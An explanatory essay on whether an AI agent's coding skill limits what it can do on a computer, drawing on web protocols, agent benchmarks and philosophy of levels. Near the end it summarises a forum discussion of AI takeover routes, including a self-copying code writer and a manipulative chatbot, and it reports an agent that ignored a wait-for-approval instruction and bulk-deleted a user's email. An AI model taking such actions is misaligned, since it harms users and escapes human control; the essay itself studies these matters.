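# The argument that all digital action reduces to code, and its limits

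## What happens when an agent acts on a computer

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, observing the results and choosing what to do next, with little or no help from a person. Most current agents combine a language model, which produces text, with a program that turns some of that text into actions. On a computer, these actions include sending email, editing files, buying goods and moving money.

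A computer carries out all of these actions the same way, by running instructions. Some people conclude that an agent's skill at writing code therefore sets the limit on what it can do on a computer by itself. Others reply that much of what people do on computers is hard for reasons that have little to do with code. Websites try to keep programs out, banks ask for proof of identity, and some tasks require persuading another person. To follow the dispute, a reader needs a rough picture of what happens between an agent's decision to act and its effect.

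### From a click to the server's reply

A person who has logged in to an account on a website wants to send a message. They type it into a text box on the page, move the pointer to the Send button and click. The mouse sends a signal to the operating system, the software that runs the machine and shares its resources among programs. The operating system identifies the window under the pointer and passes the click to that window's program, here the browser. The browser finds the button at that position and collects what the person typed.

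The browser then composes a request to the server, the computer that runs the website. The Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) sets the format of requests and replies between browsers and servers. *HTTP and Forms*, a chapter of the online programming textbook *Eloquent JavaScript*, gives the example of a form with one field for a name and another for a message. If a visitor enters the name "Jean" and the message "Yes?" and presses Send, the browser turns the form into a few lines of plain text.

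The first line contains the address within the site and the method, POST, which web developers use for requests that change something on the server. The next two lines are headers, which give the content's length (24 characters) and its format (the usual one for forms). The last line is the content, `name=Jean&message=Yes%3F`, where `%3F` stands for the question mark because some characters need a substitute code. The request contains no record of a mouse, a button or how long Jean hesitated.

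A real request has more headers than this, including an important one that carries cookies. HTTP is stateless, meaning that the protocol itself does not link one request to the next. MDN's *Overview of HTTP*, a reference page for web developers, explains that websites use cookies to make this link. A cookie is a small piece of text that the site gives to the browser, for instance at login, and that the browser sends back with every later request. The cookie links the request to an account but does not establish who, or what, is using the account at that moment.

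The browser normally encrypts the request, and the operating system sends it over the network. A program on the server checks the cookie, stores the message where the recipient can read it, and returns a reply. The reply opens with a three-digit status code. A code starting with 2 means success, one starting with 4 means there was a problem with the request, and one starting with 5 means there was a problem with the server.

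A correctly written request can still have no effect, because the server's owner decides which requests the server will accept. In one of the textbook's examples, a script that asks a server to delete a file runs without error, but the server returns 405, "method not allowed".

### The same request from a program

The person in the example could have sent the message with a program instead of a click. A web page's scripts can make requests through a function called `fetch`, which takes an address, a method, headers and content, and programs that run outside a browser have similar functions. If a program supplies the same four things the browser would have supplied after a click, the server receives the same HTTP request, byte for byte.

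The web's designers meant it to work this way. *HTTP Semantics* (2022), the Internet Engineering Task Force's technical standard for the web's protocol, defines a client as a program that opens a connection to send requests. It calls a program that initiates requests a "user agent". Browsers are only a small share of user agents, which also commonly include command-line tools, household appliances, bathroom scales and light bulbs. The standard adds that a user agent can make a request without a person using it at the time.

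A website that wants only human visitors therefore has to infer who is there. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), an article from a company that filters traffic for many websites, sorts the evidence by source. Some comes with any connection, such as the visitor's network address and details of how the encrypted session began. The visitor's software may also send information, such as a header that names the browser, or login credentials. The server observes the rest itself, such as when the request arrived. Cloudflare describes this information as inherently imprecise, because the site does not control the visitor's machine.

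The claim about identical bytes holds for the request that carries the message, but the page around the form can gather more. A website's scripts run in the visitor's browser, where they can record how the pointer moved and how the text appeared in the box. Browsers also label clicks by origin. Google Chrome's *Event.isTrusted Sample* demonstrates a property that is true when a user's action produced the click and false when a script in the page did. The page can send this data back to the server, where two visitors with identical messages may look quite different. How well such evidence works against AI agents is a separate question. Agents that operate a real browser can match people on network address and browser name, so *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) examined typing, scrolling and mouse movement to tell them apart.

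### Three ways for an AI agent to act

When an AI agent takes the place of the person with the message, its language model only requests operations. According to *How tool use works*, part of the AI company Anthropic's developer documentation, the model produces a structured request, other code performs the operation, and the result goes back to the model as new input. The model itself presses no keys and runs no programs. Agents differ in what kind of operation the model can request.

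A coding agent acts by writing and running its own programs, usually in a command line, where users type commands instead of clicking. To send the message, it would look for the service's API, an interface that lets one program give another instructions without using a screen. It would read the documentation, write a short script, run it, read any error and try again. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, say this loop is what makes such agents versatile, since they can make the tools they lack while they work. This approach requires an agent that can write correct programs and repair faulty ones, and a service with an API the agent can reach.

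Other agents call ready-made tools, which are named operations that a developer has programmed in advance. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, gives each tool a unique name and a schema that specifies the inputs it accepts. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of a simple banking agent with tools for reading a balance, withdrawing, depositing and transferring money. The developer can build checks into each tool, so that a forbidden transfer fails whatever the model outputs. An agent with a tool for sending messages would only have to select it and fill in the recipient and the text, but the agent is limited to the tools that developers have built.

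A computer-use agent works as a person does, by looking at a screen and moving a pointer or typing. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a set-up in which the model receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as a left click 512 pixels from the left edge and 742 from the top. The developer's program performs the click and returns a new screenshot when the model requests one, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. The model can choose from 17 such operations, including scrolling, dragging and zooming in on small text. It must recognise what is on the screen, point accurately and notice whether the last action worked. Anthropic warns developers that its model Claude sometimes assumes an action has worked without checking.

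Agents work more slowly through a screen than through an API, but nearly all software made for people can be used through a screen. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that many important applications have an incomplete API or one that outsiders cannot reach. An agent that can use a screen can still operate these applications.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the business-software company ServiceNow, compared the three approaches. It gave the same language models the same 729 office tasks on three business platforms, all of which had APIs. One task was to order an iPad. The tool-calling agent found the item in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead and failed the task. The browser agent reached the right page but got lost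 in the layout and never completed the order. The coding agent got the format of its request wrong and tried addresses that did not exist, but it read the errors, corrected itself and placed the order.

Browser and command-line agents performed about equally well overall, each completing between 69% and 80% of the tasks, depending on the language model. Tool-calling agents completed between 33% and 39%. Bechard and colleagues attribute these agents' failures to what their tools covered, and note that a better set of tools might do better. The number of tools does not explain the failures. Tool-calling agents succeeded less than a fifth of the time on ServiceNow's own platform, where they had 83 tools, and came closest to the other agents on a platform where they had only seven, each general enough to work on any kind of record.

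The strongest agents now do about as well through a browser as through the command line, which would have been surprising not long ago. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, recall that two years earlier computer-use agents had trouble clicking in the right place and lagged far behind agents with APIs made for the task.

In practice the three approaches overlap. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, includes a set-up in which the model writes short scripts to control a browser and also looks at screenshots of the result, so it can switch between code and screen within one task. In Anthropic's design, a click is itself a tool call, with a name and inputs like any other. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) traces how a click chosen from a screenshot also ends up as code, in the form of a call to a function that takes the two coordinates and produces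 a mouse event. From there it can follow the same route as a person's click, through the operating system and the browser to the server.

### Coding skill, autonomy and the three claims

Coding skill here means the ability to write, run and repair programs that do a specified thing. It does not include knowing what ought to be done. A programmer who can write a flawless script for paying invoices but cannot tell which invoices are genuine has coding skill in this sense but lacks another important ability.

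Autonomy is how much an agent can do, from instruction to result, without a person stepping in. It concerns ability, not permission. For example, OpenAI advises developers to keep a person involved in purchases and in anything hard to reverse, but an agent that has to wait for approval before it buys something may be able to buy it alone.

With these terms in place, the argument consists of three claims:

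- The execution claim: a computer carries out every action an agent takes on it by running instructions.
- The expressibility claim: for every sequence of digital actions there is some program that would produce it.
- The ceiling claim: an agent can do no more by itself on a computer than its coding skill allows.

People who make the argument offer the first two as grounds for the third.

The question matters in practice because evaluators, the people who test what AI systems can do, often use programming tests as a convenient stand-in for what a system could do unaided. In SWE-Bench, one of the best known, the system receives a report of a real software fault and has to write a repair, which the project's own automatic tests then check. If the ceiling claim is true, a low score on a sufficiently thorough test of this kind implies an upper limit on what the system could do alone on a computer,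 including harmful things. Otherwise, a system could score badly and still be able to do some of those harmful things.

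## The case that coding skill sets the limit on digital action

The execution claim and the expressibility claim describe computers, while the ceiling claim describes agents. To get from one to the other, the argument needs premises that connect what an agent can do with the programs it can write. Most people who make the argument leave these unstated. Spelled out, its strongest form runs like this:

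1. A computer carries out every action an agent takes on it by running instructions (the execution claim).
2. For every sequence of digital actions there is some program that would produce it (the expressibility claim).
3. An agent that writes and runs its own programs can therefore do any digital task, provided it has the coding skill to write the program for that task.
4. An agent that acts in any other way depends on programs that other people wrote, and can do only what those people provided for. To go further, it has to write a program itself.
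5. An agent can therefore do no more by itself on a computer than its coding skill allows (the ceiling claim).

Under premise 3, coding skill is enough for any digital action, so a sufficiently good programmer could do everything. But coding skill sets a limit only if an agent also needs it, since otherwise a poor programmer might still get a lot done by clicking and typing. Only premise 4 establishes that need.

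Premise 4 depends on the words "by itself". A chatbot can book a flight without writing any code if a developer has given it a booking tool. A defender of the argument would credit the booking to the developer's programming and add that the chatbot cannot help if the traveller wants something the tool does not cover. Computer-use agents are harder to explain this way, because the developer gives them only a few basic actions, such as clicks and keystrokes, which work on nearly any software.

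### Any procedure that someone can write down

The oldest support for the argument comes from the theory of computing. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a single machine that could do the work of any other computing machine, given a description of the other machine as input. Within limits of memory and time, a modern general-purpose computer can likewise carry out any procedure that someone can write as exact instructions, which is why one laptop can do accounts, play chess and send email.

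The expressibility claim is easy to show for a fixed sequence of actions, such as filling in a form and pressing Send, because the program only has to list them in order. If the right next action depends on what the server returns, the program also needs an instruction for each case. Some cases call for a judgement nobody knows how to reduce to rules, such as whether a customer's email is angry. A program can pass those cases to a language model and act on the answer.

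*ASTER* (2026), a paper on an AI agent for research into planets around other stars, describes a common view that a capable enough agent with access to a command line can in principle implement any function. The project's own experience partly supports this. Its developers first built a dedicated tool for drawing one kind of chart, then found they preferred to let the agent write the plotting code, guided by notes on style. The same thing has happened in consumer products. Treybig, who writes about start-ups at the investment firm Innovation Endeavors, recalls that ChatGPT once had special tools for panning and zooming in on a user's images. It now writes image-processing code, which can do far more.

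The theory guarantees only that a suitable program exists. The agent still has to find it.

### Agents that make their own tools

An agent with a fixed set of tools can fail an easy task because one tool is missing, like the agent in ServiceNow's study that found the iPad but had no way to order it. A coding agent can write the missing tool. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes a software-repair agent that makes tools as it works. Some are general, such as one for editing files, and others suit only the fault it is working on. The paper argues against having the agent make all its tools at the start, because it then couldn't design one for an unusual situation and because it often needs to revise the tools it has.

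*CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took the idea beyond programming. Its agent can act only by typing commands, although a command may take a screenshot, move the pointer or press a key. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its language model, the agent attempted 105 tasks on a desktop computer and saved at least one program of its own in 89 of them. It wrote 776 programs in all and reused about a quarter. In one task, it had to find the user's medical records for 2024 among the files on the desktop. It wrote a tool that combined all the image files into a single picture, to view them together instead of opening each one.

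To test how much this freedom mattered, the researchers told the agent not to create, edit or check files directly. Its average score, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, fell from 67.9% to 55.5%. The restriction also stopped the agent from keeping notes and from editing the user's documents with commands, so losing tool-making explains only part of the drop.

The same study gives less support to the idea that code can replace the screen. The agent used mouse or keyboard input in 75 of the 105 tasks, though sometimes only to bring a window to the front. Its advantage over an ordinary computer-use agent also shrank with a better model. With GPT-5.5, acting through commands raised the average score from 47.5% to 63.2%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the score rose from 62.7% to 67.9%, and the share of tasks finished in full hardly changed, at 27.3% and 27.6%.

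*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that improve themselves, describes writing the code for a new tool as only the first step and getting it to run as the bottleneck. This supports the claim that coding skill sets the limit, because running and repairing programs are both part of that skill. An agent that is bad at them cannot gain new abilities by making tools, because the tools will not work.

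### Repeating an action a hundred times

Suppose an agent has to look up the finances of every company on a list and score each one. Treybig uses a similar example to explain why code suits large jobs. An agent with ready-made tools normally goes back to its language model after every lookup to decide what to do next. A coding agent instead writes a loop, a few lines of code that the computer runs once for each company. The loop is the same length for ten companies as for ten thousand, and it applies the same steps to every one.

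In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to make a given number of separate tool calls at once. When it wrote out each call, which is the ordinary method, it made all of them in every test of up to 70 calls, in three-quarters of tests with 72, and in no test with 100. When it wrote a script instead, it made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote out 100 calls without dropping any, so the limit does not apply to every model. Scripts used more text than separate calls for small jobs, but less for jobs of more than about 26 calls.

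Code also repeats mistakes. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted an account by Summer Yue, who had asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. Her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and in doing so it lost the instruction to wait. It then deleted old email in bulk, with a note in its commands to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

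### Experiments on code and fixed formats

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on acting through code. The researchers gave 17 language models the same tools and varied only how the models called them. In one condition the models wrote Python code, an approach named CodeAct. In the other two they specified one operation at a time, either in JSON, a structured format for exchanging data between programs, or in a fixed text format.

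The researchers began with tasks that needed only one tool call, where loops and stored results don't help. Code was the best format for eight of the 17 models. They then wrote 82 harder tasks in areas such as travel planning, finance and web browsing, most of which needed several calls to several tools. Code was best, or tied for best, for 12 models on these tasks, and the researchers reported gains in success rate of up to 20 percentage points. Weak models gained little. The best freely downloadable model solved 13.4% of the harder tasks with code and slightly more with JSON.

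Those models are now far out of date, but several teams have since run the same kind of comparison. Patel and colleagues tested 14 models, released between late 2024 and July 2026, on 309 tasks from a standard test of tool use. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, simulated a company with 42 tools for jobs such as billing and scheduling, and published the analysis plan before the main test. Si, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots through either tool calls or code, with the same basic movements available in both cases.

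| Study | Language model | Tasks | Success with fixed formats | Success with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4 (late 2023 version) | 82 | 53.7% | 74.4% |
| Patel and colleagues | Average of 14 models | 309 | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Rai | Qwen3.8-27B | 119 | 85.7% | 99.2% |
| Rai | Gemma-4-26B | 119 | 86.6% | 89.1% |
| Rai | Nemotron-3-Nano | 119 | 36.1% | 55.5% |
| Si and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 700 | 63.1% | 71.7% |

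Code usually helps, but the size of the gain varies considerably. Gemma's small gain in Rai's test could be due to chance. In the robot experiment, 96 tasks succeeded only through code and 36 only through tool calls, so code did not simply add to what the agent could already do.

The average in Patel and colleagues' study obscures large differences between models. Code did as well as JSON or better for 11 of the 14 models, but three OpenAI models did much worse with it. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 81.9% to 55.0%. These models kept writing the symbol for a line break where they needed an actual new line, so any script longer than one line crashed. They could pick the right operation and fill in the right details, but could not reliably put them into a working program. With ready-made tools, they did more than their coding skill allowed. A defender of the claim that coding skill sets the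 limit would have to reply that the models did not do this by themselves, since developers had made the tools.

Rai found that an agent's success through code also depends on what it knows about the software it is using. An agent that makes one call at a time sees each result before it chooses the next step, while an agent writing a script has to plan for results it has not seen. Rai had therefore given the agents short descriptions of the data each tool returns. Without these descriptions, Nemotron's success through code dropped from 55.5% to 16.0%, well below its result with ordinary calls. Gemma's fell from 89.1% to 66.4%, and Qwen's barely changed.

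These experiments all measure whether acting through code helps an agent that already has suitable tools or basic movements. None tests whether an agent that codes badly can still act by other means.

### Coding agents at the office

People also use coding agents for tasks unrelated to software. Anthropic built its agent Claude Code for programmers, who soon began using it for "almost everything else", according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026). The company responded with Cowork, a version of the same agent for people who do not program. Anthropic's examples of tasks for Cowork include sorting a downloads folder, turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses and drafting a report from scattered notes.

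*First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) describes a test in which Willison asked Cowork to search a folder of draft articles for the unpublished ones that were closest to ready. Cowork listed the 46 recent drafts with a single command, ran 44 searches of Willison's website and recommended three drafts. Willison was pleased, although one of the three had already appeared elsewhere and was never meant for the site.

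Coding agents also contribute indirectly to tax work. OpenAI's *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* describes a system that helps a network of more than 30 accounting firms prepare tax returns, for which data entry alone can take eight hours. Codex, a coding agent, helps improve this system by learning from the system's failures in use, which engineers would otherwise have to find and fix one by one. *Among the Agents*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives one user's list of projects, including an agent that watches part of the art market and a new personal blog with its own publishing software.

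These cases show that coding agents are useful well beyond programming. They are weaker evidence of how far coding skill alone would take an agent, partly because companies and enthusiasts tend to report what worked. Ivanov and colleagues tested a coding agent on business software and found that it did simple tasks reliably but failed in characteristic ways on complex ones. The products also do more than write code. Anthropic suggests pairing Cowork with a browser extension for tasks on the web, and OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced that Codex could operate a computer alongside its user.

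### Who claims what

Hardly anyone makes the full claim that coding skill sets the limit on digital action. Some writers say coding skill is enough for nearly everything, others say it helps with everything, and very few say an agent cannot do without it. Several of these writers sell agents or services for people who build agents.

The essay *Coding Agent is All You Need* makes the boldest claim that coding is enough, describing the abilities needed to write software as "a superset of the capabilities required for almost everything". This is easier to accept if writing software includes finding out what people want and deciding what to build, which go beyond coding skill in the narrow sense. Barry Zhang of Anthropic, whom Willison quotes, was nearly as sweeping about how the company came to see Claude Code as a general-purpose agent: "bash + filesystem were all we needed". (Bash is a widely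 used command-line program.) Willison agrees that running code and commands covers almost anything, but only if the user knows what they are doing, which takes knowledge beyond narrow coding skill.

OpenAI introduced its Codex app in February 2026 with the premise that "everything is controlled by code". It added that an agent becomes more capable at all technical and knowledge work as it gets better at code. The premise is almost word for word the execution claim. The conclusion is much weaker than the claim that coding skill sets the limit on digital action, since better coding could make an agent more capable even if something else limits what it can do.

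Treybig predicts that "all agents will become coding agents", meaning that companies will build every agent with a command line, a file system and the ability to write code. The reason is that companies cannot list in advance all the tools that users might need. These agents can also use a browser and a screen, so the prediction could come true even if many tasks depended on skills other than coding. Treybig is an investor, and ends by inviting founders who work on these ideas to get in touch.

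Partee (2026) makes a similar case in *Coding Agents Are the Foundation for Every Agent You'll Ever Build*, which is based on a talk given with Harrison Chase of LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Coding agents already keep their work in files, use tools and try again after errors, and Partee thinks any agent doing complex work needs to do the same. Replacing the programmer's tools with a customer database produces a sales agent. But Partee says that authorisation is the first thing to break when a company moves an agent from a demonstration to real use. An agent that sends email or changes customer records needs permission to act for a particular person, which better code does not supply. Partee's company, Arcade.dev, sells a product for that problem.

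In *Coding is a Meta-Task*, Miessler (2026) argues that training a model to code better makes it better at solving problems of every kind, because code is a structured kind of problem solving. The essay offers no measurements. Even if studies of training on code support this claim, coding skill and other skills would improve together, and an agent could still be better at some other skills than at coding.

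The clearest and oldest claim that an agent needs coding skill concerns one particular danger. *Code Generation as an AI risk setting* (Not Relevant, 2022), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, called the ability to produce whole software projects "both necessary and possibly sufficient" for an AI system to improve itself explosively or take over. The post was mainly meant to make the risk easier to explain. People struggle to imagine a pie-baking robot that learns to program and copies itself across the internet, but can readily imagine a program-writing system that does so.

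In the comments, Esben Kran suggested that such a system could also get help from people by posting jobs on the freelancing site Upwork through its API. Others doubted that code was necessary. When Not Relevant asked for a simple route to catastrophe that did not involve writing code, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a sufficiently charismatic chatbot would be enough if it started choosing strategically what to tell people. Another commenter, AprilSR, liked the post as an introduction but worried that readers would wrongly conclude that tasks unrelated to writing code were safe.

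## The objection that running as code is not the same as being hard because of code

The charismatic chatbot that Kokotajlo imagined would act by running instructions, as any program does. But the danger would come from the chatbot's choice of words, not from the code that shows them to people, which is ordinary and already exists in every chat service.

People who raise this objection accept that all digital actions run as code but deny that this explains what makes an action difficult. They distinguish the implementation level, which is how a machine physically carries out an action, from the skill level, which is what an agent has to be good at to succeed. When a tenant writes to a landlord through a website, the implementation level includes the click, the HTTP request and the server's reply. The skill level depends on the message. A reminder about a broken boiler needs little more than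 the right address, while a request to waive a late fee may need tact and some knowledge of the lease.

### Same code, different skills

Suppose two tenants use the same online form to ask their landlord to waive the same fee. One politely cites the relevant clause of the lease and the other is rude. Their browsers send requests that differ only in the message text, and the server handles both the same way. If only the polite tenant gets the fee waived, the code doesn't explain why.

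A good negotiator uses the same ability to make an offer by email, through a web form or in a chat window, even though the programs behind these have little in common.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, made a similar point about economics and physics using Gresham's law, which says roughly that when two kinds of money have the same face value, people spend the worse kind and keep the better. Every exchange of money is a physical event, but some exchanges involve strings of shell beads, some dollar bills and some signing a cheque. A physical description covering them all would be a long list of unrelated items, and would leave out what makes them exchanges of money. Fodor concluded that even if every event in economics or psychology is a physical event, physics may not have the right vocabulary to explain it.

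Philosophers dispute how far this independence goes. Loewer (2019), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, calls Fodor's view "immensely implausible" if it is about how the world is put together, and not just about what people can know. The objection about code needs only the much weaker claim that a true description of an action as a series of instructions can leave out what makes the action hard.

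Researchers who study the mind use similar distinctions. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett mentions the best-known set, which the vision scientist David Marr published in 1982. Marr's computational level concerns what a system has to work out and why, the algorithmic level concerns the procedure it follows, and the physical level concerns the machinery. Coding skill is mostly needed after someone has settled the computational level. In Dennett's example, a person can be a financial genius and have no idea how a bank's machinery tracks its customers' balances.

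### The same argument about circuits and chess

If the execution claim alone showed that coding skill limits what an agent can do, a similar argument would show that skill at designing circuits limits what a programmer can do, because circuits carry out every instruction. Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, described computers as a stack of levels, with electronic devices at the bottom, followed by circuits, logic and programs. Engineers can explain each level in terms of the one below, but they can also work at one level without knowing the others. Newell remarked that programmers can manage "to an amazing degree" without understanding logic circuits. The argument about code would need a further premise to explain why code limits the level above it when circuits do not.

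Newell proposed another level above programs, the knowledge level. An observer at this level describes a system only by its goals, knowledge and available actions, and predicts that it will choose actions it knows will serve its goals. If a tenant wants a fee waived and knows that the landlord charged it by mistake, an observer can predict that the tenant will mention the mistake, whatever software the tenant uses. These predictions often fail, and Newell called the knowledge level radically incomplete. He also noted that errors at a lower level can cause behaviour that cannot be explained at the higher level. A negotiator whose script crashes may lose the deal for reasons unrelated to negotiation. Newell was discussing how to describe and predict systems, not which skills limit them, so his account supports the distinction between levels but does not settle the dispute about coding.

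The same reasoning can be applied to physics. Every chess move is a physical motion, and for every possible game there is some series of motions that would produce it. If the argument about code were valid, nobody could play chess better than their skill at physics allowed. The premises are true but the conclusion is false, since a grandmaster need not know any physics. The execution and expressibility claims therefore cannot establish the ceiling claim on their own, although it could still be true for some other reason.

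In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle tells a related story about chess. A scientifically trained spectator who has never heard of games sees a chessboard only between moves, and eventually works out all the rules. The spectator then pities the players, because unbreakable rules govern every move and seem to leave no room for intelligence. The players laugh and reply that the rules govern every move but do not "ordain" any of them. The spectator can deduce from the rules that a bishop will finish its move on a square of the same colour as the one it started on, but not whether the player will move it or how far. To explain those choices, the spectator would have to learn about tactics, such as the need to stop an enemy queen from threatening the king.

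A defender of the argument about code can object that chess players do not act by doing physics, whereas a coding agent does act by writing programs. This is a fair point, and some games do draw on knowledge of the level below. In another of Ryle's examples, a good billiards player needs a rule-of-thumb knowledge of how balls roll and collide. Digital tasks also vary in how much knowledge of code they require, from a lot for repairing a website to hardly any for haggling over a price by email.

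Chess by post may be a closer comparison for a coding agent. The player has to write each move legibly on a card, so someone who cannot write cannot take part. But almost everyone who plays can write a move, and their handwriting does not help predict who will win.

### Finding the right program

By the expressibility claim, a suitable program always exists, but it can be trivial to write and still hard to choose. Suppose an agent wants to buy a used van and has to make the seller an offer. The program that sends a winning offer is one line:

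`send("seller@example.com", "...")`

All the difficulty is in choosing the text between the second pair of quotation marks. The program for a losing offer differs only in that text, and an agent can write either program without knowing anything about the seller.

A sealed auction for a van illustrates the difference between running as code and being hard because of code. Each bidder submits one price without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins and pays that price. If bids are in whole pounds up to a million, there are a million possible bids, each of which can be written as a one-line program such as `bid(412000)`. A beginner can write a loop that prints all these programs within seconds. If the van is worth buying at all, the best program is the one with the lowest bid that beats every rival. But the bidder has to work out which one that is, and this depends on what the rivals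 will bid. Coding skill helps only if there is evidence for a program to analyse, such as the prices from earlier auctions.

An agent can sometimes find the right program by trial and error, if each attempt takes little effort and the result is easy to check. In software repair, the agent can often change the code, run the tests and try again. A bidder in a sealed auction gets one attempt and learns the result too late to use it. Haldar argues in *Coding Agents Are Outliers* that quick, clear feedback is one reason agents have done so well at programming, and a reason not to expect the same success elsewhere. A marketing campaign may take months to show results, and the quality of legal advice may become clear only after a case ends years later. Haldar adds that programmers have described their working methods at length online, where language models can learn from them, while experts in many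 other fields have not written down most of what they know. Haldar offers reasons for this view rather than data.

Even in programming, much of the difficulty lies outside writing code. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of making software into accidental and essential ones. The accidental difficulties come from expressing a design in a programming language and getting it to run within the limits of the machine. The essential ones come from specifying, designing and testing the ideas behind the program. Brooks thought the hard part was "deciding what to say, not saying it", and that the hardest part was deciding precisely what to build. Clients usually do not know what they want in enough detail, and Brooks believed they could not specify it fully until they had tried early versions.

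Brooks's division differs from the one between coding skill and everything else, because designing and testing a program that does a specified thing is both essential work in his terms and part of coding skill. The only essential work outside coding skill is deciding what to specify. Agents now do much of the designing and testing as well, which makes the work of deciding what to specify more noticeable. The user whose projects Hyperdimensional lists had coding agents do nearly all the programming, and concluded that the hard part was "figuring out what to type" into an empty text box.

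### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company asks an agent to get a lower price from a supplier, by exchanging messages through the supplier's website. The agent succeeds only if it does five things:

- chooses the right goal, such as which contract to renegotiate and what price to ask for
- has the facts it needs, such as what other suppliers charge
- gets into the website
- persuades the supplier's staff
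- writes working code to send and receive the messages.

The table below gives an invented chance of success for each of the five steps, assuming the steps before it succeeded. Multiplying the five chances gives the agent's overall chance of success.

| Case | Goal | Facts | Entry | Persuasion | Code | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 20.3% |
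| Perfect code | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 20.5% |
| Twice as persuasive | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 40.6% |
| Weak programmer | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.1% |
| Better research | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 24.1% |
| Any of ten suppliers will do | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.972 | 0.99 | 65.8% |

None of the chances can be greater than 1, so the overall chance of success can't be higher than any one of them. Coding therefore caps the agent's success rate, and at the starting point that cap is 99%. The cap is almost useless for predicting what the agent will do, because it would also hold for an agent that succeeded 2% of the time. The 30% cap from persuasion is much closer to the actual success rate of 20.3%.

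In this example, perfect code would add only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, while doubling the chance of persuasion would double the chance of success. Brooks reasoned in the same way about programmers' time when he argued that removing all accidental difficulties could not make programmers ten times as productive unless those difficulties took up more than nine-tenths of the work. Brooks was adding hours rather than multiplying chances, but in both cases the gain from perfecting one part is limited by how much time that part took or how much it lowered the chance of success.

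For the weak programmer, coding is the tightest of the five limits. If an evaluator learned that this agent's code works only a tenth of the time, they would have a useful cap on its success by this route: 10%. The cap becomes less informative as agents get better at coding, unless their other abilities improve so much that coding is again the weakest.

Coding skill can also raise the other chances. In the "better research" case, the agent writes a program that collects prices from hundreds of public catalogues, which makes it more likely to have the facts it needs. Repeated attempts can raise the chance of success much more. If any of ten suppliers would do, and each has an independent 30% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A short loop that contacts all ten therefore makes the step that was least likely to succeed one of the most likely.

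The loop is probably the best case for coding in the example, but it helps only if the company can use any of the suppliers and they decide separately. If the company needs one particular supplier, the loop only sends that supplier more messages. The multiplication also doesn't show whether agents that are good at coding tend to be good at the other steps, which has to be measured.

### When coding plays no part

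The table assumes that the agent writes its own code. A computer-use agent could instead read the supplier's website on a screen and type its messages there, which would require skill at operating the screen rather than at coding. If it operated the screen successfully 90% of the time and the other probabilities kept their starting values, it would complete the job 18.5% of the time.

The agent's coding skill no longer appears in the calculation, so it could be zero without changing the result. The ceiling claim implies that an agent with no coding skill could do nothing, but in this example such an agent does almost as well as one that codes nearly perfectly. The ceiling claim is therefore false here, not just uninformative. The execution claim remains true because the supplier's website still runs code for every click.

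Something similar happened in Patel and colleagues' study, where three OpenAI models did much better with ready-made tools than with their own scripts.

A defender would object that agents using other people's programs do not act by themselves. But a coding agent also depends on other people's work, including the operating system, the programming language and the websites it connects to, so by that standard no agent acts by itself. If an agent may use existing software as long as it decides what to do with it, then an agent that clicks and types also acts by itself.

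Brooks noticed in 1986 that many people who used computers every day could not write a program, yet were "adept at solving new problems" with spreadsheets and other general software. A defender might answer that a spreadsheet formula is a small program, but that reply doesn't cover people who use only email and a web browser. They can still run a business, negotiate or organise a protest from a computer, and nobody would normally say that the browser's programmers had done it.

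The defender's premise holds for some tasks. If a company wants to compare ten million records overnight and no existing software can do it, someone has to write a program, and an agent that cannot code will fail. But it does not follow that coding skill limits everything an agent can do on a computer.

### The reply that real coding skill includes knowing what to write

The defender's best reply is that the objection defines coding skill too narrowly. Companies rarely hire programmers just to turn exact instructions into code. A good programmer finds out how the client's business works, asks what the program is for and notices when the request would not solve the problem. On this view, an agent that sends the van's seller a poor offer has written the wrong program, because real coding skill includes working out what to put between the quotation marks. Brooks gives this reply some support,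 because he counted deciding what to build as part of building software.

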